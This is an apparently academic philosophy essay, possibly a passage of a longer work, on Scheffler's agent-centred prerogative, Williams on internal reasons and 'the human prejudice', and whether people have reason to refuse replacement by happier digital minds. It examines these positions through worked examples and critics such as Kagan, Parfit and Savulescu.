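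He calls this the independence of the personal point of view, and thinks a moral theory can reasonably take account of it in either of two ways. *Maximisation* counts the cellist's disappointment as a bad outcome and aims at a world where as many people as possible succeed in what they care about. Once her disappointment has been counted, it has no further bearing on what she may do. *Liberation* lets her act on her love of music even when doing so makes the overall outcome worse. Scheffler doesn't claim to prove that liberation is better, only that it is a rational response to a fact about people. His argument also doesn't depend on Williams being right, because the cellist would still have a point of view of her own even if Railton could show that consequentialism leaves everyone's integrity intact.

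In *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984), a review of Scheffler's book and two other works, the American philosopher Shelly Kagan grants that people care disproportionately about their own projects, but asks why that should make it permissible to act accordingly. An egoist could use the same argument to justify doing whatever he liked. Kagan suggests two answers, without being sure that either works. Perhaps morality can't require what people have too little motivation to do, or perhaps close relationships are valuable and need this sort of freedom. The second suggestion seems close to Railton's view, and a consequentialist could accept it without granting any prerogative.

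Scheffler admits that his rationale doesn't rule out egoism. It may satisfy someone who already believes that morality makes some demands but not unlimited ones, but it won't persuade someone who thinks the cellist ought to overcome her love of music, however natural it is.

### The rule

Scheffler rejects a crude way of limiting morality's demands, which is to require people to do what is best half the time and let them do anything they like the other half. He objects that this would split each person into a perfect consequentialist and a perfect egoist, and that it would allow a torturer to keep torturing people in the free half.

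His own rule lets people multiply their losses by some number *M*. Let *D* be how much worse the outcome will be, judged impartially, if someone does what she prefers instead of a better act. Let *S* be the sacrifice she would make by doing the better act. She may do what she prefers if, for every better act open to her,

*D* ≤ *M* × *S*

The view becomes consequentialism if *M* is zero and egoism if *M* is infinite. Scheffler does not assign *M* a specific value, and he says that any appearance of mathematical precision is artificial.

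In the earlier example, Juan's visit produces 10 units of wellbeing and the donation would produce 30, so *D* is 20. Suppose half of those 10 units are Juan's own and half are Linda's. Then *S* is 5, and he may visit if *M* is at least 4. If *M* is 6, he may visit as long as the donation would produce no more than 40 units. If it would produce more, he must send the money. He may also send it when he is permitted to visit, and Scheffler would regard that as going beyond duty.

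Taken literally, the rule multiplies only Juan's loss. Linda's 5 units count once, like anybody else's, so he is permitted to go because of how much he would mind staying at home.

### Permissions without prohibitions

Most people think that we needn't always do what is best, and that sometimes we mustn't. They think a surgeon must not kill one patient to save five, for example. Scheffler calls such prohibitions *agent-centred restrictions*. He feels their appeal, but he can't find a good reason for them.

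Suppose that unless Alice harms one innocent person, five other people will each do exactly the same harm to a different innocent person, and nothing else is at stake. A restriction forbids Alice to do the harm. But if the harm is so objectionable, it seems irrational to forbid the act that would minimise it. The cellist's independence doesn't justify the restriction, because it explains why she needn't give up music for famine relief but offers no reason to stop her if she wants to.

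Scheffler therefore describes a *hybrid* theory, on which we may always do what is best but don't always have to. He says in the preface to the revised edition that he meant it mainly as a challenge to defenders of common-sense morality to explain their restrictions, and to consequentialists to explain why they allow no prerogative when there is a decent rationale for one.

### The rich uncle

Kagan points out that the rule depends only on the size of the losses, not on who causes them. Suppose $10,000 is worth a tenth of a unit to a comfortable woman, and would save a stranger who has 40 good years left, each worth one unit. Most people think she may keep the money. For the rule to allow this, *M* has to be about 400, since *D* is 39.9 and *S* is 0.1. But if her rich uncle also has 40 good years left, and she would inherit $10,000 from him, the same *M* seems to let her kill him. A smaller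 *M* would forbid the murder, but would also require her to pay to save the stranger.

Scheffler replies in "Prerogatives Without Restrictions", an essay in the revised edition, that the two cases are less alike than they look. The murderer's $10,000 comes with guilt, fear and the risk of prison. If these would harm her by more than a tenth of a unit, she loses nothing by letting her uncle live, so *S* is zero and she has no permission to kill him.

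This covers nearly everyone, but someone with no conscience and a foolproof plan still seems allowed to kill. Scheffler doubts that the murder would be good even for the killer. He adds that a society where people routinely killed for profit would be far worse than one where people kept their savings. That is surely true, but the rule applies to acts one at a time, and a single secret murder doesn't create such a society.

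Scheffler then suggests a *no-harm* version of the prerogative. People may favour their own interests, but not by harming others, unless the harm produces the best outcome overall. He had once given up this version because he thought that any reason to forbid harming people for one's own gain would also be a reason to forbid harming them for the greater good, which would bring the restrictions back, but he later changed his mind. Prohibitions on harm are easier to teach and obey than requirements to help, and they fit our ordinary sense of what a person is responsible for. Since the prerogative needs some limit, these are reasons for it not to permit harm, but they don't imply that Alice would be wrong to harm one person to protect five.

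He presents this as an argument with considerable force, not as a proof. It seems strong enough to protect the uncle from his niece, but it wouldn't protect him from someone who could do more good by killing him than by doing anything else.

### What a refusal would cost

In the settlement, the energy that supports one person could support 120 equally happy digital minds. Suppose the same is true of the whole world, where eight billion people each have 40 years left at one unit a year, and that making way would cost them those years. The table shows how large *M* would have to be for people to refuse. It measures outcomes by total wellbeing because the argument for replacement does. (Scheffler himself would give extra weight to people who are badly off, and he leaves open how to compare populations of different sizes.)

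| Who refuses, and for how long | Sacrifice if they gave way (*S*) | Loss from refusing (*D*) | Smallest *M* that permits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, who keeps only her own place for 40 years | 40 | 4,760 | 119 |
| All eight billion, for 40 years | 320 billion | 38 trillion | 119 |
| All eight billion, who keep the world human for a million years | 320 billion | 952,000 trillion | about 3 million |
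| One person with the deciding vote, for 40 years | 40 | 38 trillion | about 950 billion |

The prerogative does better here than one might expect, because an *M* of 400, which lets the comfortable woman keep her $10,000, also lets each person live out her life. Anyone who thinks she may keep her savings while strangers die can hardly believe that she must die to make room for 120 digital minds.

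But the sacrifice of people now alive is fixed, while the loss from refusing grows with every year that humans remain. With an *M* of 400, the permission to refuse ends after about 134 years. A larger *M* would extend the permission, but with any finite *M* it ends eventually, and sooner if the machines could spread to other planets.

It also matters whether people may add their sacrifices together. The person with the deciding vote decides for everyone, but the rule multiplies only her own loss, so she would need an *M* of about 950 billion to do what everyone could do together with an *M* of 119. Scheffler considers three views of what governments may do, without choosing between them. On the first, a government has no personal point of view and must do what is best, so it would have to bring about a replacement that each of its citizens was free to refuse. On the second, it may favour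 its own citizens somewhat. On the third, citizens may pool their prerogatives and instruct the government to use them, provided it gives their interests no more weight than they could individually. The third view seems right for a decision that nobody can make alone.

Leaving *M* without limit would solve the problem but permit too much, since a man could then let a billion people die to save his finger. In a footnote, Scheffler raises the more attractive possibility that some sacrifices are so great that morality can never require them, however much is at stake. If dying is one of them, morality cannot require anyone to die to make way for machines.

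This would protect people from a violent replacement but not from the gradual one that Shiller suggests. Suppose that each person then lives out her life but loses the equivalent of four good years, because her work will come to nothing and she will have no grandchildren. That may fall below the cap. To refuse for a million years, people would now need an *M* of about 30 million, ten times as much as before. The gentler the replacement, the harder it becomes to justify refusing it. (Scheffler has since argued that humanity's end would be a very great loss to people now living, but even if it cost them all 40 years, they would be back at three million.)

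A change in Scheffler's wording may help more than any cap. In his book, he compares a person's sacrifice with how much worse the *outcome* would be. In his later essay, he compares it with the net loss to *others*, as Kagan does in his review. The difference is slight for Juan, since *D* would be 25 instead of 20. But if we never create the digital minds, nobody loses, so on the later wording an *M* of 1 would permit everyone to refuse for ever. Scheffler gives no sign of having intended this. Anyone who thinks, like Narveson, that we have no duty to create happy people will find it the natural reading, while a total utilitarian will prefer the original wording. Once digital minds exist and need the energy, the two versions give nearly the same answer.

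### Permission without protection

Even a generous prerogative gives nobody a *duty* to resist replacement. If a resident refuses to make way for the successors and her neighbour helps to build them, both act permissibly under the hybrid theory. She can try to change his mind, but the theory gives her no grounds for accusing him of betraying anyone.

The prerogative also doesn't protect her from him. Since the hybrid theory always permits bringing about the best outcome, Scheffler accepts that one person may sometimes force another to do what she was free to refuse. He points out that using force usually has considerable bad effects, which count in deciding which outcome is best. In the settlement they might not count for enough, since the digital minds would soon make up for them, as they would for the residents' grief. The no-harm version wouldn't help her, because it forbids harm only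 when the harm doesn't bring about the best outcome. It might even restrict her, since she could decline to build happy machines but couldn't destroy existing ones if that made the outcome worse.

The residents need a restriction on harming people if they are to be protected from replacement and not merely excused for refusing it, but Scheffler found such restrictions paradoxical. Still, a reader may reasonably be more confident that the surgeon mustn't kill his patient than that philosophers have already found a rationale for every sound prohibition. Scheffler, who describes himself as sympathetic to common-sense morality, treats the missing rationale as a reason to keep looking for one.

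### The man on the bed

In *Consequentialism, Integrity, and Ordinary Morality*, the philosopher Alex Rajczi argues that integrity can't justify nearly as much freedom as most people think they have. He says ordinary morality requires us to keep our agreements, often to help our families, to do a great deal of good when it requires very little sacrifice, and to spend some time and money on the worst off. Otherwise, it lets us do as we like, provided we harm nobody.

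Rajczi then imagines a man lying on his bed and wondering whether to go to the gym. He knows that he always feels better when he goes and guilty when he doesn't, but he stays where he is. He has broken no promise and neglected nobody, so ordinary morality permits this. But he isn't pursuing a project or making himself happy. If we are excused from doing what is best only because morality must leave room for our projects and our happiness, he ought to get up and do as much good as he can. Scheffler's formula gives the same result, because the man would sacrifice nothing by getting up, and multiplying zero by *M* still gives zero.

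One might reply that people need idle time to function, but Rajczi finds it hard to believe that they need as much as ordinary morality allows, which could be most of a lifetime for someone who makes few promises and has self-sufficient relatives. A more promising reply is that morality allows people free time however they use it, much as a liberal government leaves citizens alone even when they choose badly. But someone who accepts this reply values being left alone for its own sake and hardly needs to mention integrity.

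Suppose two residents of the settlement vote against replacement. One has spent her life keeping her grandmother's language alive. The other doesn't care what happens after his death and votes no out of habit. If integrity is what justifies refusing, only the woman is entitled to vote no. And if schools stopped teaching children to care about humanity, the next generation would have less to lose and therefore a weaker right to refuse.

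### Weighting by connection

Scheffler's rule gives extra weight only to the agent's own interests. Eigenism, the alternative to utilitarianism that AI Frontiers recommends, gives different weights to different people. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, holds that a rational person tries to make this sum as large as possible:

*V* = *c*₁*w*₁ + *c*₂*w*₂ + *c*₃*w*₃ + …

Here *w* is how well each being's life is going, and *c* is that being's *connectedness* to her, or how much of her identity that being carries. Her identity includes her memories, values and relationships, so her husband carries a good deal of it and a stranger almost none. An egoist sets *c* at 1 for himself and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian gives everyone the same *c*.

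Hendrycks complains that Scheffler treats partiality as a "hall pass", a permission to fall short of the ideal, whereas for Eigenism it is the ideal. Eigenism can therefore give opponents of replacement a reason why people *ought* to resist, which Scheffler couldn't. But it also takes away the freedom to be generous. In Hendrycks's illustrative estimates, a person's own wellbeing counts about 77 billion times as much as that of a stranger from the same culture. By those weights, someone who gives a kidney to a stranger has made a mistake, unless the donation also benefits her or the people close to her. Scheffler would say that she did more than she had to.

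Unequal weights don't by themselves prevent replacement. Suppose the settlement counts each resident's wellbeing fully and each digital mind's at one hundredth. The 1,000 residents then count for 1,000 units a year and the 120,000 digital minds for 1,200, so the digital minds still outweigh the residents. At one thousandth, the digital minds count for only 120, but slightly more than a million of them would outweigh the residents. Any fixed weight above zero, like any finite *M*, can be overcome by large enough numbers.

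Hendrycks tries to prevent this by discounting whatever many beings have in common. He divides an identity into pieces of information and shares the credit for each piece equally among everyone who carries it. If only two people remember a lullaby, each gets half the credit for it, while a billion beings who speak English each get a billionth of the credit for that. He takes the idea from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who worked out how to divide credit among contributors to a joint result. Connectedness therefore falls as similar beings multiply.

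Suppose that 90% of the settlement's identity consists of local history and friendships that only the residents have, and that the other 10% is language and general knowledge that digital minds would share. With the residents there, total connectedness is 1, so at one unit of wellbeing each, the settlement scores 1. If equally happy digital minds replace them, the local 90% disappears. The minds divide the remaining 10% among themselves and score 0.1 in total, whether there are 120,000 of them or 120 billion.

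This answers the argument from numbers, but not the argument from happiness. If each digital mind had 20 units of wellbeing a year, the score would be 0.1 × 20, or 2, and replacement would win again. When Hendrycks proves that adding a vast population makes a community worse off, he assumes that the newcomers are less happy than the people already there, but Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries might be far happier. The discount therefore doesn't rule out replacement by a utility monster. Hendrycks says that a distant utility monster would have no connection to the community, but by his own formula a mind that shared the community's language would have some.

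The weights also give very little importance to most of humanity. Hendrycks estimates that one colleague has a connectedness of 0.0026, and that all 7.8 billion foreign strangers have 0.0049 between them. Two colleagues would therefore count for more than every foreigner combined, if each person stood to lose the same amount. Hendrycks calls the figures illustrative and adds separate reasons not to harm strangers, based on the benefits of living among people who condemn cruelty. But if a man needs to justify saving his wife instead of a hundred drowning strangers, a theory that would let him save two colleagues instead of all the foreigners in the world needs much more justification.

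## Asking whether anyone has a reason to comply: Williams on internal reasons

Scheffler's prerogative may excuse a resident of the settlement from making way for digital minds, but it presupposes that she has some reason to do so. In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams (1979) argues that a person has a reason to do something only if it connects with something she already cares about. In *Internal Reasons and the Limits of Philosophy*, Wilson (2016) regards this claim as the key to Williams's critical view of moral theory.

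### Gin, petrol and the army

In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insist that there is a reason for him to join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers and family pride requires it. Owen hates everything about military life.

Williams distinguishes two things the family might mean when they say Owen has a reason to join the army. They might mean that joining would serve some motive of his. This is a claim about an *internal* reason, and it is wrong if he has no such motive. Or they might mean that he has a reason to join regardless of what he cares about. This is a claim about an *external* reason, and they would not withdraw it because of anything they learned about his feelings. Williams thinks that claims about external reasons are false, incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else.

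Williams holds that a person has a reason to do something only if, in his later wording, there is a "sound deliberative route" to it from the motives she already has. These motives make up her *subjective motivational set*, or *S*, which includes her loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and ways of judging things good or bad, as well as her desires. *S* needn't be selfish, and it can change because she can reason from it to conclusions she hasn't yet reached. She can therefore have a reason to do something she doesn't feel like doing.

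A sound route can't depend on a false belief. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic, and the bottle he takes for gin contains petrol. He has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, though he thinks he has. If he drinks it, we can explain why, and he has acted rationally given what he believed. He also has a reason, unknown to him, to leave the bottle alone, because he would want to if he knew what was in it.

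Deliberation also involves more than finding means to an end. People work out how to fit two aims into one week, decide which aim matters more, or ask what would make for an entertaining evening. They also use their imaginations, which can create or destroy a desire. Williams mentions someone who thinks he has reason to promote some development only because he hasn't imagined clearly enough what it would be like.

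### The argument

Williams's case against external reasons goes roughly like this:

1. If something is a reason for a person to act, she could act for that reason, and it would then explain what she did.
2. Only something that motivates a person can explain what she does intentionally.
3. An external reason holds whatever her motives are, so it can't by itself explain anything she does.
4. Her *belief* that she has such a reason could explain it, but once she has the belief she also has a motive, and so an internal reason.
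5. A defender of external reasons must therefore say that anyone who deliberated correctly would come to have this belief and this motive, whatever she cared about before.
6. But deliberation has to start from some motive. If she can reach the new motive by reasoning from her old ones, the reason was internal all along. If she can't, correct deliberation won't get her there.
7. So there are no external reasons.

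The fifth step is needed because Owen's family want to say that he was overlooking something, and not every way of changing his mind would show that. They might make a speech so stirring that he enlisted that afternoon, with both the belief and the motive, but this wouldn't show that he had overlooked anything before. One might answer that any rational person is disposed to do whatever he believes there is reason to do, so Owen will be moved as soon as he believes his family. Williams replies that this only postpones the problem, because it doesn't explain what Owen would be believing.

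The first step is less secure than it looks. The man with the bottle has a reason not to drink, but while he thinks it is gin, that reason can't explain anything he does. So Williams can require only that a reason could move a person if he knew the facts and had thought and imagined well enough, not that it could move him as he is now. A critic can then argue that if we may correct the man's beliefs before asking what would move him, perhaps we may correct Owen's values too.

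Williams would say that Owen can use new facts to pursue what he already cares about, whereas new values would replace what he cares about. Sobel, who rejects the argument, quotes a later essay in which Williams insists that "it must be a mistake simply to separate explanatory and normative reasons", meaning the reasons that explain what people do and the reasons they ought to act on. The argument is plausible but not a proof. His opponents still have to explain what could make one set of values correct for everybody, and they have tried to do so in quite different ways.

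### Korsgaard: what reason might require

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, separates the doubt that reason alone requires us to do anything from the doubt that it could move us to do it. She argues that the second doubt depends on the first. If reason did require us to respect other people, for example, a rational person could be moved by that requirement, and someone who wasn't moved might be irrational. Rage, grief or illness can stop people from taking even the steps they need for their own ends. A grieving man who badly wants to keep his house may leave the bank's letters unopened, but we would still say he has a reason to open them.

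Williams accepted some of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that Kant thought people would recognise the demands of morality if they deliberated correctly from any *S* at all, and that this is best seen as "a limiting case of internalism". So his thesis doesn't refute Kant's view, which he rejects because he doesn't believe that being rational commits anyone to morality. In *Practical reason and the requirements of internalism*, James Coleman similarly replies on Hume's behalf that Korsgaard begs the question of what counts as rational.

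Korsgaard seems right that Williams can't settle the matter by appealing to motivation alone. But she would still have to show what reason requires, and even if she did, that might not help Sidgwick, because Kantians don't add up wellbeing. If reason requires respect, a resident of the settlement may have a reason not to enslave digital minds but no reason to make way for them.

### McDowell: conversion

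In *Might there be external reasons?* (McDowell, 1995), John McDowell objects to the fifth step because he doesn't see why a person must reach a new motive by deliberating. A good upbringing can teach someone to see what matters, and an adult who missed it may need something more like a conversion. Suppose a man who has always laughed at drunks spends a month in a hospital bed next to one. He stops laughing, though no argument has changed his mind, and it seems natural to say that he now sees something he was missing. For McDowell, what counts as a reason depends on what would move an ideally virtuous person, who sees such things correctly.

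Williams replied that people have to take account of the ways they fall short of that ideal. A virtuous man can meet a friend in a casino, but a recovering gambler has good reason to suggest a café. He also thought that a statement about someone's reasons should be about that person in particular, and that only internalism makes sense of this, since we learn nothing about Owen's motives from those of a virtuous person.

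Williams and McDowell disagree less than they seem to. Williams says that rational thought shades into inspiration and conversion with "no fixed boundaries", and he counts this vagueness in favour of his view. It may let him say that the man in hospital had a reason to stop laughing, if the man already had some sympathy for people in trouble. According to the encyclopedia, McDowell may not be defending external reasons at all, because someone who literally sees something new acquires a new internal reason, and the same should be true of someone who sees that a joke is cruel.

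A bigger difficulty is that people also convert to things they later regret. Suppose a resident hears a talk about the happiness of digital minds and leaves longing for them to replace humanity. McDowell can say that she has seen the truth only if a virtuous person would agree with her, and people who disagree about replacement will probably also disagree about whether a virtuous person would favor it.

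### Parfit: what counts in favour

Parfit (1997), in *Reasons and motivation*, thinks we should regard all reasons as external. On his view, reasons are facts that count in favour of doing something, whether or not they move anybody. If a man jumps into a canal because he falsely believes his hotel is on fire, the belief explains his jump but gives him no reason to make it. If he hasn't noticed that the canal is frozen, the ice is still a reason not to jump.

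Williams could accept both verdicts, because the man presumably wants to live. He and Parfit would disagree about someone who needs medicine but has no interest in his health. Williams thinks that when we tell such a person he has a reason to take it, we often suspect that "really at some level he must want to be well". But if the person doesn't want this, isn't mistaken about anything, and couldn't come to care by sound deliberation, Williams says he has no reason to take the medicine. Parfit can say that the medicine would save the person's life, and that this counts in favour of taking it however he feels.

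Most people will probably agree with Parfit here. But Parfit (2001) admits that "counts in favour" means roughly "gives a reason for", and that he can't explain the idea in other terms. He thinks this is no worse than being unable to explain time without words that already refer to time. Williams found talk of external reasons mysterious, and thought people who relied on it to accuse others of irrationality owed them a clearer explanation of the charge.

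Parfit (2006), in *Normativity*, retells a story of Hare's that shows how deep the disagreement goes. A young Swiss guest of Hare's read a book by Camus and concluded in despair that nothing matters. Hare persuaded him that to say something matters is to express concern about it, so we can always ask whose concern it is. The young man was concerned about several things, so he cheered up. Parfit thinks Hare missed the point, because suffering matters in a sense that doesn't express anybody's concern.

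Sidgwick's standpoint gives everyone a reason only if "reason" is used in something like Parfit's sense. But one can accept that sense without accepting Sidgwick's conclusions. The man may have a reason, in that sense, to take the medicine because it would save his own life, but it doesn't follow that everybody has a reason to increase total wellbeing.

### Whether the residents have a reason

Suppose Ruth lives in the settlement. She loves her family, helps strangers when she comes across them, and has never cared how much wellbeing the universe contains. An adviser tells her that she has a reason to make way for 120,000 digital minds. On Williams's view, the adviser is wrong if no sound reasoning leads from something she cares about to making way for them.

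The adviser can still call her selfish or short-sighted. Williams thinks such criticism can be sensible, and that the trouble with egoists isn't usually irrationality. The adviser can also say that things would be better if she gave way, and Williams suspects that people who talk about external reasons often mean little more than that. But if the adviser says she is being irrational while admitting that nothing in her motives supports the charge, Williams calls this "bluff".

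This answers the bolder of the two claims Sidgwick may have been making when he wrote that a rational being is bound to aim at the general good, but it doesn't answer the claim that Ruth acts immorally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a moral demand not to rob banks might apply to a robber even if he had no reason to obey it. Impartial morality could similarly demand that Ruth make way even if she had no reason to. It would be harder to blame her for refusing, though, because on Williams's view we treat the people we blame as having had a reason to do the right thing.

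The adviser may be right about her neighbour, who may well have an internal reason to accept replacement if he is as impartial as Zell Kravinsky tried to be. That wouldn't settle what he should do, since he may have stronger reasons to refuse, but the advice would appeal to something he cares about. Whether he has this reason also depends on the facts. If he welcomes the digital minds because he thinks they are happy, and they feel nothing, he has no internal reason to accept replacement, just as the man who mistakes petrol for gin has no internal reason to drink it.

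Ruth can also be mistaken about her reasons. If she would hate to let anyone suffer and doesn't know that some digital minds are in pain, she has a reason to help them that she hasn't noticed. So she can't dismiss the adviser just by saying that she doesn't care. Queloz (2024), in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, argues that Williams was explaining why people have the reasons they have, not telling them to inspect their motives before they act. We need eyes to see, but we don't see our own eyes when we look at a tree. Similarly, a man who thinks that everyone deserves equal consideration is thinking about other people, even though his own concern for equality gives him a reason to act on the thought.

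Williams compares an internalist to an adviser who takes the words "If I were you" seriously. Such an adviser would have to learn what Ruth cares about before telling her what she has reason to do. A less scrupulous adviser might tell her that she has a reason in the hope of making it true. If Ruth respects him and wants his respect in return, his telling her that she has a reason to make way may give her one. Queloz describes this possibility, which Williams suggested and the philosopher Miranda Fricker developed.

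### How far sympathy could carry her

Hardly anyone cares only about themselves, so perhaps Ruth's ordinary motives give her more reasons than she realises. The encyclopedia's bank robber probably wants to belong to a society and to have other people's affection, and he can reason from those desires to the conclusion that he shouldn't rob banks. But this argument works because robbery threatens what he wants. Replacement would end the society that Ruth wants to belong to, so the same motives give her a reason to refuse it.

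Sympathy looks more promising. If she minds when a dog is in pain, she may have no good ground for ignoring a machine's pain once she learns that the machine is conscious. Her sympathy then gives her a reason to relieve its suffering, and perhaps a reason not to build machines that would suffer. It gives her much less reason to build happy ones, because if she doesn't build them, there is nobody to feel sorry for.

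She might still come to want them to exist if a good description of their lives moved her, as a description of humanity's future moved many people in Schubert's surveys. But Williams would want her to imagine humanity's end as well, including the last school closing and nobody being left who could understand her grandmother's songs. Some people who liked the idea of replacement might then lose their desire for it, and others might not.

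An impartialist will say that if one digital mind's happiness gives Ruth a slight reason to make way, the happiness of 120,000 should give her a very strong one. Ruth can agree that numbers matter, since each mind would be as real as the first. But Williams says that when motives conflict, a person can decide which has most weight with her without supposing that they all supply different amounts of a single commodity. Ruth may therefore care more about 120,000 minds than about one without caring 120,000 times as much, and her motives need not determine how many minds would outweigh her family.

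Michael Smith expects deliberation to take Ruth further. *Why Prefer a System of Desires?* (Hills 2008) explains that Smith largely accepts Williams's account but thinks that full deliberation includes making one's desires systematically justifiable, and that it would make the same demands on everybody. Hills denies that rational deliberation requires desires to be systematically justifiable. Even if it does, Ruth could have a perfectly systematic set of desires by thinking that all beings, digital minds included, should look after those closest to them, so wanting consistency wouldn't by itself lead her to favour the greatest total.

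Fairness could take Ruth further than sympathy. Suppose she believes in sharing scarce things equally, and someone has already built the 120,000 digital minds. With the 1,000 residents, there are 121,000 beings, and an equal split would give each 1/121 of the energy a person needs. That is almost enough to run a digital mind, but every resident would die. Ruth might decide that fairness doesn't require equal shares when they would kill people, or that those who were there first may keep what they need. But she couldn't say the advice had nothing to do with her motives. If she sees this coming, her sense of fairness gives her a reason to stop anyone from building so many minds.

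### Savulescu's charge

The Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu thinks Williams needs internalism to defend special concern for human beings. In a 2010 essay, he contrasts *desire-based* reasons, which depend on what we care about, with *value-based* reasons, which come from facts such as the badness of pain. He complains that Williams explains why we favour certain things but neglects the reasons we have to favour them. If all reasons were desire-based, Savulescu says, parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to care, and "anything goes".

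Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, replies that Williams argued against value-based reasons rather than neglecting them. He also thinks Savulescu leaves out deliberation. If indifferent parents could come to care by thinking and imagining more, they already have a reason to care. This is true of many indifferent parents, but not all. If no sound deliberation could ever lead a father to care about his son, Williams can only call him cruel and has to deny that he has any reason to care, a conclusion Savulescu can reasonably find hard to believe.

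Grau's more important reply is that the defence of humanity doesn't need internalism. If external reasons exist, some of them could be reasons for human beings to care about humanity. It is hard to see how anyone could show that parents have an external reason to care about their children without leaving room for a similar argument about humanity. Grau also observes that Savulescu gives no specific argument for an external reason to value consciousness or rationality instead. Savulescu argues that what most of us already care about is whether a being is a person, and cites our willingness to disconnect feeding tubes from patients in a persistent vegetative state. This appeals to motives we already have, so an internalist could make the same argument.

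Grau seems right about this, although Ruth's position would be less secure if external reasons existed. She might have one to stand by humanity and another to accept its replacement, and how much she cared wouldn't decide which was stronger. Savulescu allows that self-interest is a separate source of reasons, so a person might have most reason to save herself even when morality required her to die for better beings. But that wouldn't give Ruth much reason to resist a gradual replacement that let her live out her life.

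She may not want to rely on internalism in any case. Suppose her neighbour is building the digital minds and she wants to tell him he has a reason to stop. If he doesn't care about humanity, and no sound reasoning would lead him to, Williams's thesis implies that he has no such reason. She can still call him heartless and bring up her children to feel as she does. Williams thinks people have reason to pass on such dispositions partly because they have them themselves, but the neighbour can give the same reason for passing on his own.

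## Deciding whether loyalty to humanity is a prejudice

If Ruth tells her neighbour that she opposes replacement because she wants human beings to continue, he can reply that she is only biased towards her own kind, as the registrar is towards his own race. Critics call this bias *speciesism*. Williams ironically called it "the human prejudice", and in his essay of that name he argues that it isn't a prejudice like racism.

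### "It's a human being"

People who hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building send all the help they can without asking what the people inside are like. Williams concludes in *The Human Prejudice* that "it's a human being" works as a reason on its own. He doesn't see how it would help to add that human beings have languages, literatures and technology. That would explain why we may kill insects to protect our crops, for example, only if it were simply better for us to flourish than for them, and he thinks insects are as amazing as anything evolution has produced.

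Some critics think that anyone who favours human beings must believe that human beings matter more in absolute terms. Williams replies that they only have to matter more *to us*. A woman who cares more about her own son than about the boy next door needn't think her son is the more important child.

Other critics say that "she's one of us" is what a racist says. Williams answers that racists seldom relied on that reason alone, but also needed falsehoods about the people they oppressed. People who favour human beings do so openly, as when they talk about human rights, and don't seem to need such falsehoods. He admits that this doesn't prove they are free of prejudice, since a critic could say that the prejudice goes so deep that nobody can think of an excuse for it.

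Williams also points out that other animals can't argue with us, so the only question about them is how we should treat them. A white man who thought this was the only question about black people would already be prejudiced. This difference doesn't help Ruth much, though, because digital minds might argue very well.

Singer thinks we should ignore species and look at each individual's own characteristics. He thinks killing is especially serious when the victim is a *person*, roughly a being aware of itself as existing over time. An embryo isn't yet a person in this sense, someone with severe dementia may no longer be one, and a non-human could be one. Williams asks why self-awareness should count when being human doesn't. If self-awareness counts because we value it, being human should count too, since we also value human beings. If it counts because the universe is simply better for containing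 self-aware beings, the argument relies on the cosmic importance that Williams rejects.

Singer can answer that suffering is what finally matters, and that persons can suffer in special ways. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")* give a simpler reply, that someone can deny that human beings deserve special treatment without leaving the human point of view. This seems right. Williams has shown only that Ruth's values don't need a better justification than Singer's, not that Singer's are mistaken.

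### Visitors from space

No other creature on earth can appeal to its own species in an argument, so Williams imagines visitors from space who can. In the case he finds easy, they come to destroy us, as in the film *Independence Day*, and we fight them. If they wanted to eat us, he thinks it would be crazy to debate whether they had a right to. He quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner on being attacked by a tiger: "I defend against him not my right, but myself."

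Williams also imagines visitors who are kind but revolting, with faces that seethe with what look like worms, and who would like to live with us, "rather closely". A philosopher may remind us that their kindness, unlike their looks, is morally significant. Williams then supposes that they also want, without any aggression, to make the world more disgusting by our standards, and he doesn't say what we should do. He later suggests that two species might accept the same moral principles and still be too different to live together, in which case they might do best to sign a non-aggression pact and keep their distance.

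The case is harder if the visitors are reasonably good-looking, benevolent, and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence makes a society unstable, so they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and, where necessary, our other peculiarities. Williams expects human beings to divide into *collaborators*, who accept this on principle, and *resisters*, who organise under a banner such as "Defend humanity". He compares the resisters to Basque separatists. Although "Basque" isn't an ethical concept, loyalty to one's people is, and he thinks we already have a concept of loyalty to our species. We use it whenever we help someone because she is human, but we never have to spell it out because no other species can make the same appeal.

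The collaborators aren't confused. They have to use arguments that other humans can follow, but the visitors may accept the same arguments. Williams even grants that if the two species are to live together on shared principles, and those principles rule out our peculiarities, the collaborators are right.

Williams then supposes that the visitors, still fair-minded and well informed about our history, conclude that we are beyond reform and that things will never improve in this part of the universe until we are gone. The collaborators might agree. If they hesitated, they couldn't rule out that their hesitation was one more self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left at this point is "Which side are you on?"

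### What the question proves

Williams's question is awkward for anyone who rejects loyalty to humanity but has assumed that doing so could never commit her to helping end the species. She has to choose a side, but the question doesn't show that she would be wrong to choose the visitors. Singer, whom Grau quotes, thinks it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge would ever decide to remove us. But he says that if our removal really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should reject the instinct to side with our species and answer, "I'm on the side that does what is right."

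Grau admires the candour of Singer's answer, but it doesn't settle much, because the resisters also think they are doing what is right. They disagree with Singer about whether loyalty can be part of what makes an action right, and neither his answer nor Williams's question is an argument about that.

Savulescu is less direct. Grau objects that Savulescu's appeal to self-interest changes the subject, since Williams wanted to know whether a morality without species loyalty could permit resistance. Savulescu does say that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line". He also thinks that moral status comes in degrees, so cleverer people have a stronger right to live. Many readers will find this harder to accept than speciesism. One danger of basing moral status on traits instead of species membership is that people have those traits to different degrees.

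A racist could ask Williams's question too. If a colleague offered to marry the interracial couple, the registrar could ask her which side she was on. Williams knows this, and mentions the "coercive rhetoric, the lies about differences, and the sheer violence" that often go with group loyalty. But he relies heavily on the lies to distinguish racism from loyalty to humanity, and Savulescu objects that racists need not have lied. We can imagine an honest racist who says only that white people are his people. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these prejudices have actually worked. That is a fair reading of Williams, but the honest racist would still be wrong, so lies cannot fully explain why racism is wrong.

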